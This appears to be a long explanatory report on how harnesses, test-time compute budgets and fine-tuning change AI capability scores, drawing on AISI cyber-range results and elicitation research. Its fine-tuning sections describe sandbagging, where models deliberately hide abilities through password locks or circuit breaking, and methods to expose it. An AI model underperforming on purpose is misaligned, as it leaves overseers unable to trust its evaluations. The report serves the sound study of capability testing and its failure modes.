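PRO-LONG, the harness that Fox and colleagues built at Duke University, is a middle case. It writes every board, action and outcome to a log, which can exceed 300,000 lines, and lets the model search the log and run code. Its instructions are only about 30 lines long. Fox and colleagues tested it on the public games, allowing at most 500 actions per game, against the same coding agent without the log. They then removed tools from the version with the log to see which ones mattered. The scores are for GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.4% with the official harness.

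| What GPT-5.5 could use | Score, public set |
|---|---|
| All tools, no log | 24.0% |
| Log, reading files only | 23.1% |
| Log, plus text search | 27.2% |
| Log, plus text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log, all tools | 41.2% |

The gain came from using code on a complete log, and neither helped much alone. With the log but no search or code, the model did about as well as it did with every tool and no log. When Fox and colleagues made the harness compact the context at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the score fell only for the version without the log. They also tested erasing the agent's other files after every call, which lowered the score by about four points without the log and made almost no difference with it.

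In one game, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, the model wrote a small simulator without being told to and searched for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs with the log, compared with an average of 34.2% without it. In games where the current board shows nearly everything that matters, the model did well even without the log, which added little.

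More detailed instructions added little. A rival harness called WorldModeler gives the agent about 600 lines of instructions for building and maintaining a simulator, along with helper scripts and an image of the board. It scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5, less than four points above PRO-LONG, and used 5.8 times as many tokens. If the expert instructions were the main reason for the high scores, PRO-LONG should have scored far lower without them. The log also helped in NetHack, a long dungeon game unrelated to ARC-AGI-3. Over five successive games, GPT-5.6's best progress score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

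These results have limits. Scores vary a lot from run to run, and GPT-5.5 reached 60.1% when Fox and colleagues took the best of five runs on each game. Two of the models they tested came out after the public games did, which may have given those models an advantage. The computer also searches thousands of possible routes, which the model might not manage by reasoning alone. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG and watched it write separate programs for mazes, combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats such a result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. This is fair, but choosing the right program and writing it correctly is itself an ability, and anyone who gives the model a computer will benefit from it.

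Competition entries are harder to interpret because they change many things at once. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that keeps confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that outlast its context window. Using a compressed open model on a single graphics card, it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which ranks entries and is separate from the 25 public games. Some of Frieder's entries also used further training, and Frieder credits the combination of many choices rather than any single one. The score therefore shows what a small, well-designed system can do, but not how much the memory files contributed.

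In other cases the harness itself does the task. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked strong models to build harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The task was 3,900 questions from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Each builder saw a sample of 195 questions with answers, tested its harness on them, then submitted it for the full test. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% without a harness and 91% with the best one, which GPT-5.5 built. All 57 harnesses built for GPT-5.4-mini raised its score.

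Much of what Qian and colleagues call a transfer of capability from strong models to weak ones bypassed the weak model. In the best run, ordinary code answered 86% of the questions without consulting GPT-5.4-mini. In three others the share was between 98% and 100%, with accuracy of 88% to 91%. Across the runs for which they could trace each answer, the share answered by code had a correlation of 0.72 with final accuracy. One of the four tests is mostly about whether a character saw something change, which a builder can turn into a rule. The harnesses built by GPT-5.5 averaged 100% on that test, while GPT-5.4-mini alone had scored 50%. Applying such a rule doesn't take theory of mind, and neither score is much evidence of whether the model has it.

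Part of the gain may still reflect GPT-5.4-mini's own ability. Every harness included code to enforce the answer format, so some may have fixed the format of answers that a plain test would have marked wrong. GPT-5.4-mini also built its own harnesses, which raised its average to 71% on one coding platform and 66% on another. Code produced many of those answers too, but this time GPT-5.4-mini had written it with the help of the sample answers. That code is much like the simulators in PRO-LONG, and it is reasonable to count its results as something GPT-5.4-mini can achieve.

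Testers can check whether an ability comes from the model or the harness by putting a much weaker model into the same harness. If the score barely changes, the harness was supplying the ability, as it would if its code answered every question. A harness that only preserves a model's reasoning would do little for a model with no useful ideas. Testers can also count the answers the harness produced without the model, as Qian and colleagues did, and try the harness on tasks its designer has not seen.

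A buyer, or a regulator worried about attackers, needs only the combined score of the model and its tools and memory. Anyone predicting how the model will do on a different task also needs to know how much of that score came from the tools and memory, because they may not be available there.

An elaborate harness can also hide ability. Qian and colleagues had five of the builders make harnesses for a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which averaged 76% when called directly. The model's overall average rose with the harnesses, but almost all of the gain came from the test that a simple rule can solve. On a test of nested beliefs (what one person thinks another person thinks), its average fell from 82% to 77%. Every builder's harness lowered the model's score on at least one of the four tests. A tester who adds a harness therefore also needs to run the model without it.

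## How the amount of computing at test time changes scores

Besides choosing a model, a prompt and a harness, a tester must decide how much computing the model may use on each task. Researchers call this inference compute, or test-time compute, and usually count it in tokens. Raising the usual token limit has turned many failures into successes in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, but it barely changed scores on a test of medical advice.

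### Serial and parallel computing

A model can use more computing at test time serially, with later work building on earlier work, or in parallel, through several fresh attempts that share nothing with one another. In serial use, the model can reason for longer before each reply. It can also take more steps if the harness uses compaction to keep the run going after the record outgrows the context window. If the tester accepts more than one answer, the model can continue after its first by revising it or trying another approach.

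Suppose the budget is 10 million tokens. One run can use all of it, or ten runs can use a million each. None of the short runs can finish a task that takes 3 million tokens. But if the model often commits early to a wrong idea, ten runs give it ten chances to avoid the mistake, whereas a single long run may use most of its tokens on that idea.

### What the repeated-attempts formula assumes

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

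P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 20% of single attempts (p = 0.2) and gets five attempts (k = 5), the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one success is about 67%.

The formula is right for one task with a known p, but it goes wrong when a tester uses an average over many tasks. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a set 40% of the time and the other half never. Its average is still 20%, but five attempts solve only about 46% of the set, because more attempts don't help with the tasks it never solves. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a real example. Meta's Llama 3 8B solved problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, 27% of the time on average. The formula predicts that ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Using the measured rate for each problem instead gives 61%, because the model almost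 never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Testers avoid this error by working out the chance for each task separately and then averaging. If a model makes N attempts at a task and c of them are correct, the standard estimate for k attempts, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the N − c failures) / (ways to choose k of all N attempts)

With two successes in ten attempts and k = 5, this is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the measured rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula gives 67%. Estimates made this way tend to be too low because they are equivalent to drawing five attempts from the ten when the same attempt can be drawn more than once.

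Both formulas count a task as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user benefits only if they can tell which attempt that is. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, with one attempt and 56% with 250. The software's own tests could identify the working repairs. On MATH there was no such check. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy when choosing one answer by majority vote or with a scoring model rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

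A checker that makes mistakes puts a ceiling on the gain. Let τ be the share of right answers that it accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and suppose the user picks at random among the accepted answers. Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a right answer after k attempts is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k), where a = τp and s = a + f(1 − p)

If p is again 0.2 and the checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, five attempts give 58% instead of 67%, and no number of attempts gives more than 71%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that more computing produces more false passes along with the true ones and cannot separate them. Adding checkers helps less than one might hope. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight language models used as judges.

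A pass@k score is therefore realistic for someone who can check the results, such as an attacker, who can usually see whether a break-in worked. It is less realistic for a patient who gets ten different pieces of medical advice and has no comparable way to test them.

### The AI Security Institute's 2026 study

The broadest experiment on computing budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five tests. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The study also reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to 12 models and seven tests.

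FrontierMath consists of advanced mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many academic fields. TerminalBench tests technical work at a command line, and SWE-Bench Pro tests changes to real software projects. HealthBench Hard tests a model's replies in medical conversations, and a second model grades those replies against marking schemes written by doctors. Of the two cybersecurity tests, one has 71 puzzles in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text, and the other, "The Last Ones", is a single long attack on a simulated company network.

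McFadyen and colleagues capped each run at between 5 and 30 million tokens on the five main tests, 50 million on the cybersecurity puzzles and 100 million on the simulated network. These caps count everything the model reads as well as what it writes, so a long run can use much of its budget rereading its own record. All six models worked in the same simple harness, with compaction. The researchers limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per reply throughout, so the study measures the effects of longer runs, repeated submissions and parallel attempts, but not of longer reasoning before each reply.

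Each model did five runs of every task under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the harness replied to each submission with "Your answer has been saved" and a prompt to refine the answer or try something different. In the other, called oracle feedback, the harness also reported whether the answer was right, or on HealthBench how many points it had earned, and ended the run at the first fully correct answer. A run could include up to 999 submissions. To prevent endless loops, the harness stopped a run when a second model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

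From these runs, McFadyen and colleagues drew a cumulative success curve for each model and test. For run i with final score s_i, first reached after κ_i tokens, the curve is

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the overall curve is the average of S_i(t) over all runs. Suppose three of five runs at a task succeed, after 1, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the other two never do. The curve stands at 20% from 1 million tokens, 40% from 3 million and 60% from 8 million. One set of long runs thus gives a score for every smaller budget. The scores for small budgets are approximate, because a model that knew it had only a million tokens might have worked differently.

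To find out whether a curve was still rising when the test stopped, they measured growth at the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the average score in percentage points. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from the last doubling into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 60.0% at 5 million tokens to 61.5% at 10 million, g is 1.5/0.301, or about 5 points. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

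### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table compares the score at each test's usual published budget with the score at the study's cap. Each gain is an average over the six models and both feedback conditions, followed by the spread. The last column divides the average gain by the logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew, since some budgets grew much more than others.

| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Cap, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
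|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread across models is almost as large as the average gain, so the average is a poor guide to what any one model would gain. The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget rose by only about a third and all six models were still improving at the cap. HealthBench scores are flat, rising by a third of a point with a budget 625 times as large.

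The usual budgets for the two software tests also vary widely, from under a million tokens to the figures in the table. A tester at the low end would miss much more of a model's capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a companion article from July, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two tests by about 25%. Readers often cannot tell which end of the range a score comes from, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for the seven tests gave no token limit.

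On the cybersecurity puzzles, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. In an earlier experiment with the security company Irregular, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points, and there was no obvious budget at which to stop testing.

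McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. At the cap, splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, and on HealthBench, with replies marked as pass or fail, from 50.1% to 78.4%. It added only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench, where each attempt needs many steps to succeed. Ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but not until at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. For three of the newer models, splitting the budget lowered the FrontierMath score. These are pass@k scores, so only someone who could recognise the best of ten medical replies would benefit from the large gain on HealthBench.

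### Why a fixed budget can understate newer models more

A newer model may score higher because it solves tasks that no earlier model could, solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, or solves them more often. McFadyen and colleagues measured these as reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for tasks within its reach, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solves those tasks.

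The analysis covers six tests and leaves out the simulated network because it is only one task. Newer models had greater reach on all six tests and better reliability on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four tests and did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity puzzles, reach improved mostly on the harder tasks.

Harder tasks tend to need more computing, so a low cap hides a newer model's successes on them without lowering the score of an older model that cannot do them. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task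 took millions, and AISI estimates that a week-long task would take billions.

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures progress by the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimate for the leading models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours, and the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. The 14-hour figure is uncertain. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, the longest task in the set took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so the figure is probably an extrapolation.

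This pattern may not apply to every test. Newer models gained less than older ones from parallel attempts on all five main tests. On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, they also tended to gain less from repeated submissions, partly because they got more right the first time. AISI also says that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks. And a strong enough model can finish long tasks with few tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt with a cap of only 2.5 million tokens. The cap did not lower its score on those tasks, but they were too easy to show how much more it could do.

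AISI keeps the 2.5-million cap for its long-run trend because the cap makes results comparable and because success rates are too high to calculate a horizon without it. The cap is a reasonable way to compare models, as long as nobody treats the result as the most a model can do.

### How the scoring affected the gains

Oracle feedback gives a model information that few users could supply, since a chemist who already knew the answer to a question would have little reason to ask it. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with oracle feedback and 9.3 without it. The effect of a larger token budget also fell without oracle feedback, from 15.5 points to 8.3. Oracle feedback made a smaller difference on SWE-Bench Pro, and no statistically clear difference to whether runs eventually succeeded on the other three tests. Oracle feedback is also more realistic for software and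 hacking, where running the code or trying the attack gives much the same information.

McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model given feedback could reach the right answer by guessing. They also checked whether lenient grading could explain the gains, since a model that submits many answers has more chances to get a wrong one accepted. Two stronger models re-marked a sample, which showed that the original grader had passed only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, though it had failed 22 of 184 right ones.

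The main curves also use the best submission in each run, even when the model had no way to identify it. McFadyen and colleagues rescored the no-feedback runs by their first or last submission, which is closer to ordinary use. This lowered scores on most tests, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good reply and then made it worse. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct answer once they had found it. In a small trial, having a language model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some tests.

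The FrontierMath result is the weakest part of the evidence because the study used only 12 problems. Each problem counts for 8.3 points, so an average gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems per run. The problems are public, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. Larger budgets plausibly improve mathematics scores, but the size of the gain could be quite different on a larger set of problems.

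Other features of the study probably led it to underestimate the gains. It used a single simple harness, whereas better memory alone raised scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games by tens of points. It also left out more elaborate methods, such as starting several runs and continuing only the most promising.

### "The Last Ones"

The simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", shows what a larger computing budget can do on one long task. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps to complete, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database by finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’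 Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours.

That paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needed no special skill to get them. The best single run reached only step 22.

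Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack in April 2026. A later version of it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. No model that AISI tested finished with less than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a cap of 10 million would have reported that even Mythos Preview could not finish. But the larger budget wasn't enough by itself, since Opus 4.6 failed with 100 million.

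The repeated-attempts formula suits this case because there is only one task and success is obvious. If GPT-5.5's true success rate is 30%, five attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. A real attacker might not get five attempts, because a failed one could alert the network's owner. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### What larger budgets cost

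A run of 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made the least progress of these models. In AISI's experiment with Irregular, runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Almost any attacker can afford one run, but a tester has to pay for several runs of many tasks, and do so again for every new model.

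Irregular suggests using cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example, 100 runs at $1 each produce 2 successes, or $50 per success. With a $10 limit per run, the 100 runs cost $1,000 and produce 40 successes, or $25 each. With a $40 limit, they cost $4,000 and produce 50, or $80 each. Cost per success is lowest at the $10 limit, and AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on their difficult tasks. But a model can still succeed more often above the limit with the lowest cost per success. In the example, raising the limit from $10 to $40 adds ten successes.

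A cheaper model given more attempts can sometimes outscore a more expensive one. In 2024 experiments by Brown and colleagues, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite problems with five attempts at each, for a total of $10.80, while GPT-4o solved 24.0% with one attempt at each, for $39.

Newer models can also complete a difficult task for less money. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost a median of $429 and took a median of 42.6 hours, compared with $168 and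 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. A budget of $200 per run would therefore have been enough for most of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes, but probably too little for most of GPT-6 Astra's.

### When a larger budget helps little or does harm

Later studies in 2026 also found that the effect depends on the model and the task. FrontierML, a test that Induction Labs released in October, gives an agent 12 hours and a budget to spend on computing and data for 21 long machine-learning tasks. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that raising the budget from $10 to $50 lifted Claude Opus 5.5's score from 45.4 to 52.4, and that $200 took it to 58.8. The score rose about 10 points per tenfold increase in budget, with no slowdown at the top of the range. Kimi K3.1 Pro rose only from 25.5 to 29.6 over the same range, or about 3 points per tenfold increase. Testing only at $10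 would have understated the gap between the two models at $200 by 9 points. The budget can pay for training new models as well as the agent's own tokens, so these gains are not purely from inference compute.

In security work, the effect of spending differs between attack and defence. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated what each completed run would have scored with a lower spending limit, which avoids comparing unrelated runs. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, success rose with the budget. On BOTS, where an agent investigates an attack from security records, finding the right records mattered more than spending more on the search, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some other models.

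Extra computing can lower a score when the agent lacks information it needs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied the computing budget and the information given to agents on an astronomy task, estimating redshift (how far a galaxy's light has shifted towards red). The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. With no extra information, a larger budget lowered the average score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because agents went further with a wrong approach. When agents had a description of the interface they had to use, a larger budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. With the full protocol, every run matched the reference score, so the budget made no difference.

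## What fine-tuning can reveal, and what it may teach

Unlike prompts, harnesses and token budgets, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and it sometimes brings out an ability that no prompt had revealed. The result is harder to interpret, because a model that does better after training may have had the ability all along or may have learned it during training.

### Two ways to train a model for a test

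The tester trains the model on some of the tasks and compares its scores on the rest, the held-out set, before and after training. Keeping the two sets separate stops the model from passing by memorising answers.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, which are tasks paired with good answers written by a person or another model. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives each token of those answers a higher probability. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. The model attempts each task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

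Reinforcement learning stalls when every attempt at a task fails, because there is no better attempt to reinforce. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) gives this as a reason to teach new abilities with demonstrations, since a model can learn from an expert's answer even if it would never have found that answer itself. But there may be nobody who can write the demonstrations if the model's hidden ability exceeds that of its testers. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that demonstrations can also lower a model's ability when a different model wrote the reasoning in them, so testers should keep the score from before training as well.

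Redwood Research considers two common elicitation methods for arguments that a model is safe. One is fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself.

### Hiding a known ability

If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40% to 60%, the tester still can't say how well the method worked, because the model's true ability might be 60% or 90%. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability they had already measured.

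They started with a strong model and a much weaker one, and collected an answer from each for every problem in a training set. They then trained a copy of the strong model, called a password-locked model, to give the strong model's answer when the prompt contained a password and the weak model's answer otherwise. The locked model's score without the password is the starting point, and its score with the password is a known target. If it scores 10% without the password and 50% with it, an elicitation method that reaches 46% without using the password has recovered 90% of the hidden performance.

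The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the weak answers followed a wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby", so that the model would respond only to the right one.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a program, and answering MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. They used separate problems to lock the models, unlock them and run the final test.

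### How few demonstrations it took

On tasks that call for a long written answer, training many times on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The exception was MMLU, which has one-letter answers and took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a single letter gives the model less to learn from than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

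The quality of the demonstrations limited the result more than their number did. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below their level with the password, however many examples they saw. This matters for real safety tests because, according to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. They argue that such a test supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to.

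On the task of explaining mistakes, even training on the reference explanations left a large gap. Training on the strong model's own answers closed it. A correct demonstration can therefore be poor training data if it is hard for the model to imitate.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem, because there were too few good answers to reinforce. It failed completely when the locked model produced random tokens.

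### Harder locks

A password-locked model may be easy to unlock because the locking training changed little beyond its final output. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues made locked models that were harder to unlock by adding circuit breaking, which also trains the model's internal activity to differ when the password is missing. They compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on both kinds of model.

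Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers as it runs, without changing its weights. A researcher records the activations under two conditions, such as with and without an instruction to reason, and takes the difference as a direction. Adding that direction to the activations on a new task pushes the model towards the behaviour, in this case reasoning. This can work well on models that haven't been locked. *The Master Key Hypothesis* took a direction from one model, adapted it to fit another, and, without further training, brought a base model close to the performance of its fully trained version.

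In Hofstätter and colleagues' multiple-choice test, prompting unlocked both kinds of locked model, but steering unlocked neither. On a programming task, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken model. The researchers found signs that combining methods helps, and they recommend fine-tuning whenever testers can use it.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on the same two kinds of lock. In the table, "supplied opening" means the tester starts the reply with a phrase that commits the model to giving the correct answer. The instruct models, unlike the base models, have been trained to follow instructions.

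| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

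These figures seem to contradict the advice to prefer fine-tuning, since five examples in a prompt easily beat ordinary fine-tuning on both password-locked models. The likely reason is that the fine-tuning used too few demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four in their main comparison, and if they did the same here, the poor result fits the finding that fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions takes hundreds. Fine-tuning with so few examples was also unreliable. On the password-locked base model, scores from full fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 17 points across five runs.

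No prompt worked on every model either. Five examples unlocked the password-locked base model but left the circuit-broken one at 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A tester who tried only that prompt with the circuit-broken model would have missed more than half of what the supplied opening revealed. The comparison doesn't include scores with the password, so it shows which methods did better but not how much ability remained hidden.

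### Finding the parts that hold a model back

The last row of the table comes from Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which is based on attention heads, the components in each layer that pick out information from earlier tokens. A large model has hundreds or thousands of these heads. The researchers asked four models the same 400 MMLU questions under two separate prompts, one telling them to answer correctly and one giving them a reason to fail. They recorded each head's output and linked the heads whose outputs rose and fell together across the questions.

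Heads that normally work as a group were less tightly linked when the model was failing on purpose. This held for all four models and for all four ways of sorting heads into groups. The drop was small, between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points of all possible links, but rewording the honest prompt changed the figure by at most 0.24 points.

Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the small share of heads that had lost the most links. Mistral-24B's MMLU score under the prompt to fail rose from about 24% to 53.0%. Switching off the same number of random heads left it at 22.4%. Qwen3-32B's score rose from about 27% to 64.8%. Without the prompt to fail, switching off the chosen heads lowered scores by at most 1.25 points across the four models.

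A further version also trains small adjustments to the chosen heads on four demonstrations. It brought Mistral-24B to 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for full fine-tuning, and its results varied much less between runs. Its advantage is mainly over other training methods. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-32B scored 73.0%, higher than with any training method, but the same kind of prompt lowered Mistral-24B's score to 15.6%.

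The method needs a record of the model trying and a record of it failing. Niyigaba and colleagues could create both with prompts, though for the locked models they supplied the opening of each reply and used the results as a substitute for honest effort. A tester who doesn't know whether a model is holding back has no obvious pair of records to compare.

### Whether the training taught the ability

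Switching off an attention head adds no information about history or chemistry, so the extra correct answers must come from information the model already contained. Training on correct answers may add an ability the model lacked, as some harnesses do, so a higher score after training doesn't show that the ability was already there.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that training elicits a capability if the model could already produce the behaviour in a realistic number of attempts, and creates one if the behaviour was previously out of reach. Elicitation only makes the behaviour more frequent. They argue that knowing whether a model was trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning isn't enough to tell which has happened.

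Their account of reinforcement learning shows how a large gain can come from an ability that was already present. Many training methods penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. Under such a penalty, the ideal result is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

Here p₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training, q(y) is its probability afterwards, R(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a right answer a and a wrong answer b, it follows that

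q(a)/q(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × e^((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Suppose a model chooses between these two answers and the wrong one is 50 times as likely. The right answer earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.25. Training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e⁴, or about 55, so its probability rises from 2% to 52%, although the model could already give that answer before training. If the wrong answer had been a billion times as likely, it would still be about 18 million times as likely after the same training. In practice, training would change nothing, because the model would never have produced the right answer during it.

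A tester can apply Li and Liu's distinction by giving the model many attempts at a task before fine-tuning it. If the model succeeds more often than chance, fine-tuning probably revealed the ability rather than taught it. Failure is weaker evidence that fine-tuning taught the ability, because a model deliberately trained to hide an ability can fail almost every time despite having it.

Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it matters for security. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to unlock an ability a model already has, whereas teaching it a new one takes more data and effort. But if someone can train the model to do harm with little data and effort, the harm is equally possible whether the training revealed the skill or taught it.

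### Counting what the model had to learn

One way to tell the two apart is to measure how much a model learned on the way to its new score. Donoway and colleagues count this in bits. Before training on each example, they measure how badly the model predicts the correct answer. This loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the answer, so a probability of 1/16 is a loss of 4 bits and a probability of 1/2 is a loss of 1 bit. They then subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples and add up the differences:

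EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Excess description length (EDL) is the sum of ℓᵢ − L over the training examples, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it and L is the finished model's average loss. If a model has losses of 4, 1, 1 and 1 bits on four examples and a final loss of 1, its EDL is 3 bits. If a second model also goes from 4 bits to 1, but takes 10,000 examples with an average loss of 2.5, its EDL is 15,000 bits. Both models start and finish at the same level, but the first probably needed only a hint about what the tester wanted.

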